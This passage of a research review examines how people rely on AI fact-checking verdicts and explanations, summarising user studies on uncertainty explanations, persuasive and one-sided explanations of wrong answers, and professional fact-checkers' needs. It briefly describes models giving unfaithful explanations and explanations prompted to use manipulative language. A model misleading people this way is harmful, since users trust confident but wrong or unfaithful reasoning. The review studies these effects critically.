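Participants had to choose between "Use AI prediction" and "Do more research". The researchers first planned to ask whether each claim was true or false, but in trial sessions people read the evidence and largely ignored the model. The final experiment therefore measures how people rely on the model, not how accurately they judge claims. In the table, a good choice means following a correct verdict or declining a wrong one. The row for good choices is calculated from the two rows above it.

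| Measure | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed correct verdicts | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Followed wrong verdicts | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Good choices | 69.6% | 68.3% | 68.7% |
| Rated usefulness (1 to 7) | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.70 |
| Rated helpfulness (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |

People rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than the bare restatement, but they made good choices at almost the same rate in all three groups. Ratings alone would have made the explanations look effective. The restatement scored 4.70 out of 7 for usefulness, which suggests that people rate almost anything fairly highly. Explaining uncertainty instead of the verdict had no clear advantage in ratings or choices.

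"Good choices" is a rough measure, because doing more research on a correct verdict with 31% certainty is a reasonable precaution. The lack of a significant difference between the groups also doesn't prove that explanations have no effect. Based on the published test of reliance on wrong verdicts, the gap between any two groups has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Compared with no explanation, verdict explanations could have raised the rate at which people followed wrong verdicts by as much as 13 points, or lowered it by as much as 5.

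Another limitation is that each combination of correctness and certainty had only two claims, so one unusual claim could have greatly affected the results.

Some of the uncertainty explanations were hard to follow. One was about the claim that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating the energy used to build it, and the evidence included a headline denying that a professor had said this. The explanation described the headline as contradicting the claim, then described a few words from the same headline as agreeing with it. One participant found some explanations "very contradictory and confused". The researchers had already edited the explanations by hand for length and structure, so CLUE's unedited text might have done worse.

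Participants also followed high-certainty verdicts more often than low-certainty ones (62.6% versus 46.5%), although half of the verdicts at each level were wrong. This is reasonable for people who don't know that the certainty score is uninformative, and it shows how poor calibration can mislead users.

### Reading the evidence

Warren and colleagues found that 64% of participants opened both evidence passages for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies that they cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources, whereas in this study the passages were one click away in the same window. Participants said they had used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, the explanation in 51.8% and the certainty score in 31.0%.

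Explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading, since people who received one were much less likely to open every passage. Their choices were no worse overall, so the explanations may have saved effort. The researchers suggest that access to evidence helps prevent people from accepting wrong verdicts (overreliance). Testing this would require another group that saw explanations without the passages, because all three groups had access to the evidence.

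In an additional analysis in Sun's thesis, people followed the model in 50% of the decisions where they said they had used the evidence and in 64% of those where they hadn't. Reading the evidence may have made them more critical, or they may have read it because they already doubted the verdict. The analysis doesn't separate correct verdicts from wrong ones, so it can't show whether the extra scepticism was justified.

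Across all participants, trust in the system correlated positively with following its advice (0.43), but the correlation was negative within each group (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). The groups' average levels of trust and agreement are too similar to produce this reversal, so at least some of these figures must be wrong.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

People often have no evidence to check. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied this situation using mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian entrance exam. The participants were high school graduates, who could follow the explanations but probably could not solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from a model, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group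 saw different material with the answers. The rates for wrong answers below are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Full written reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
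| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their results support a weaker conclusion. People who saw the model's full reasoning made just as many correct judgements as those who saw arguments on both sides. Each group made only about 190 judgements, so even the gap between 54% and 60% could be due to chance. Still, people who saw arguments for and against accepted wrong answers least often, so such arguments are worth testing on fact-checks.

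The argument for the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers by 5 points. In the fact-checking experiment, where people could read the evidence, verdict explanations raised it by 4 points. Both increases are within the margin of error, so the two studies together don't show that being able to read the evidence removes the persuasive effect.

In a larger study, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) ran two experiments with 705 Americans in total. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each one with a chatbot that could search the web, and rated it again. The chatbots ran on GPT-5.1 and gave a verdict with a short explanation and sources. The verdicts were right about 80% to 91% of the time. The table gives the average change in trust.

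| Headline and chatbot's verdict | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, people lost about as much trust as they gained when it correctly called one true. People were harder to convince that a false headline was true. He and colleagues configured the chatbots to lean left or right politically, but this made little difference to how much the chatbots changed people's trust.

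The wrong verdicts were the chatbots' own errors, so they probably involved harder headlines, on which people may also have been less sure of their own opinions. Every chatbot gave reasons with its verdict, so the study can't show how much of the change came from the explanation. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested persuasiveness itself by prompting for neutral, somewhat persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations. But the most persuasive ones also contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which might explain any difference in their effects.

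Feedback about a model's mistakes only partly helps people. In an experiment with science questions, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people trusted an unreliable assistant less once they learned the right answers. But even after four errors in a row, it persuaded them 61% of the time.

People also seem poor at recognising unfaithful explanations. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues in which users who saw the two kinds separately rated answers with unfaithful explanations as just as trustworthy as answers with genuine ones. In Palod and colleagues' own experiment, participants found the model's written reasoning and its summary the least helpful for understanding how it had reached its answer. They found the arguments for and against more helpful, even though a different model had written these afterwards.

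A better test would ask people to predict how editing the evidence would change the model's verdict. For example, a person who had read a faithful explanation of the bridge verdict should be able to predict that deleting "university" would change it. Mayne and colleagues ran a similar test with language models in place of people.

### Professional fact-checkers

Most of these participants were crowd workers, and professionals may respond differently. In their 2025 paper on fact-checkers' needs, Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which free-text explanations helped laypeople identify false information but didn't help journalists. In another study they cite, journalists who tried an automated tool said it classified only 59% of claims accurately and that only 58% of the evidence sentences it found were relevant.

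Their interviews suggest why a fluent explanation may not be enough. The fact-checkers wanted sources they could open, and they wanted the software to point to the exact part of a document, recording or video that mattered. The researchers recommend that it also identify any missing information so that a fact-checker can ask an expert. Seven of the ten wanted to know where the system came from, especially what data it was trained on. A Nigerian journalist, for example, had found that most tools couldn't handle African accents.

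Several interviewees didn't know how to interpret certainty scores. One asked what the difference was between 65 and 74. Technical detail didn't necessarily help. An American journalist recalled a tool that linked to a 20-page academic paper on deep learning, which she couldn't follow. She would have preferred a plain account of the search, such as which tweets the tool had processed, from what period and with which keywords.

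Developers can reliably report which searches a model ran and which pages it opened, because software can record both. They have no comparable record of how the model weighed the passages it found, so an explanation of that step still needs a faithfulness test, even if people rate it as helpful.
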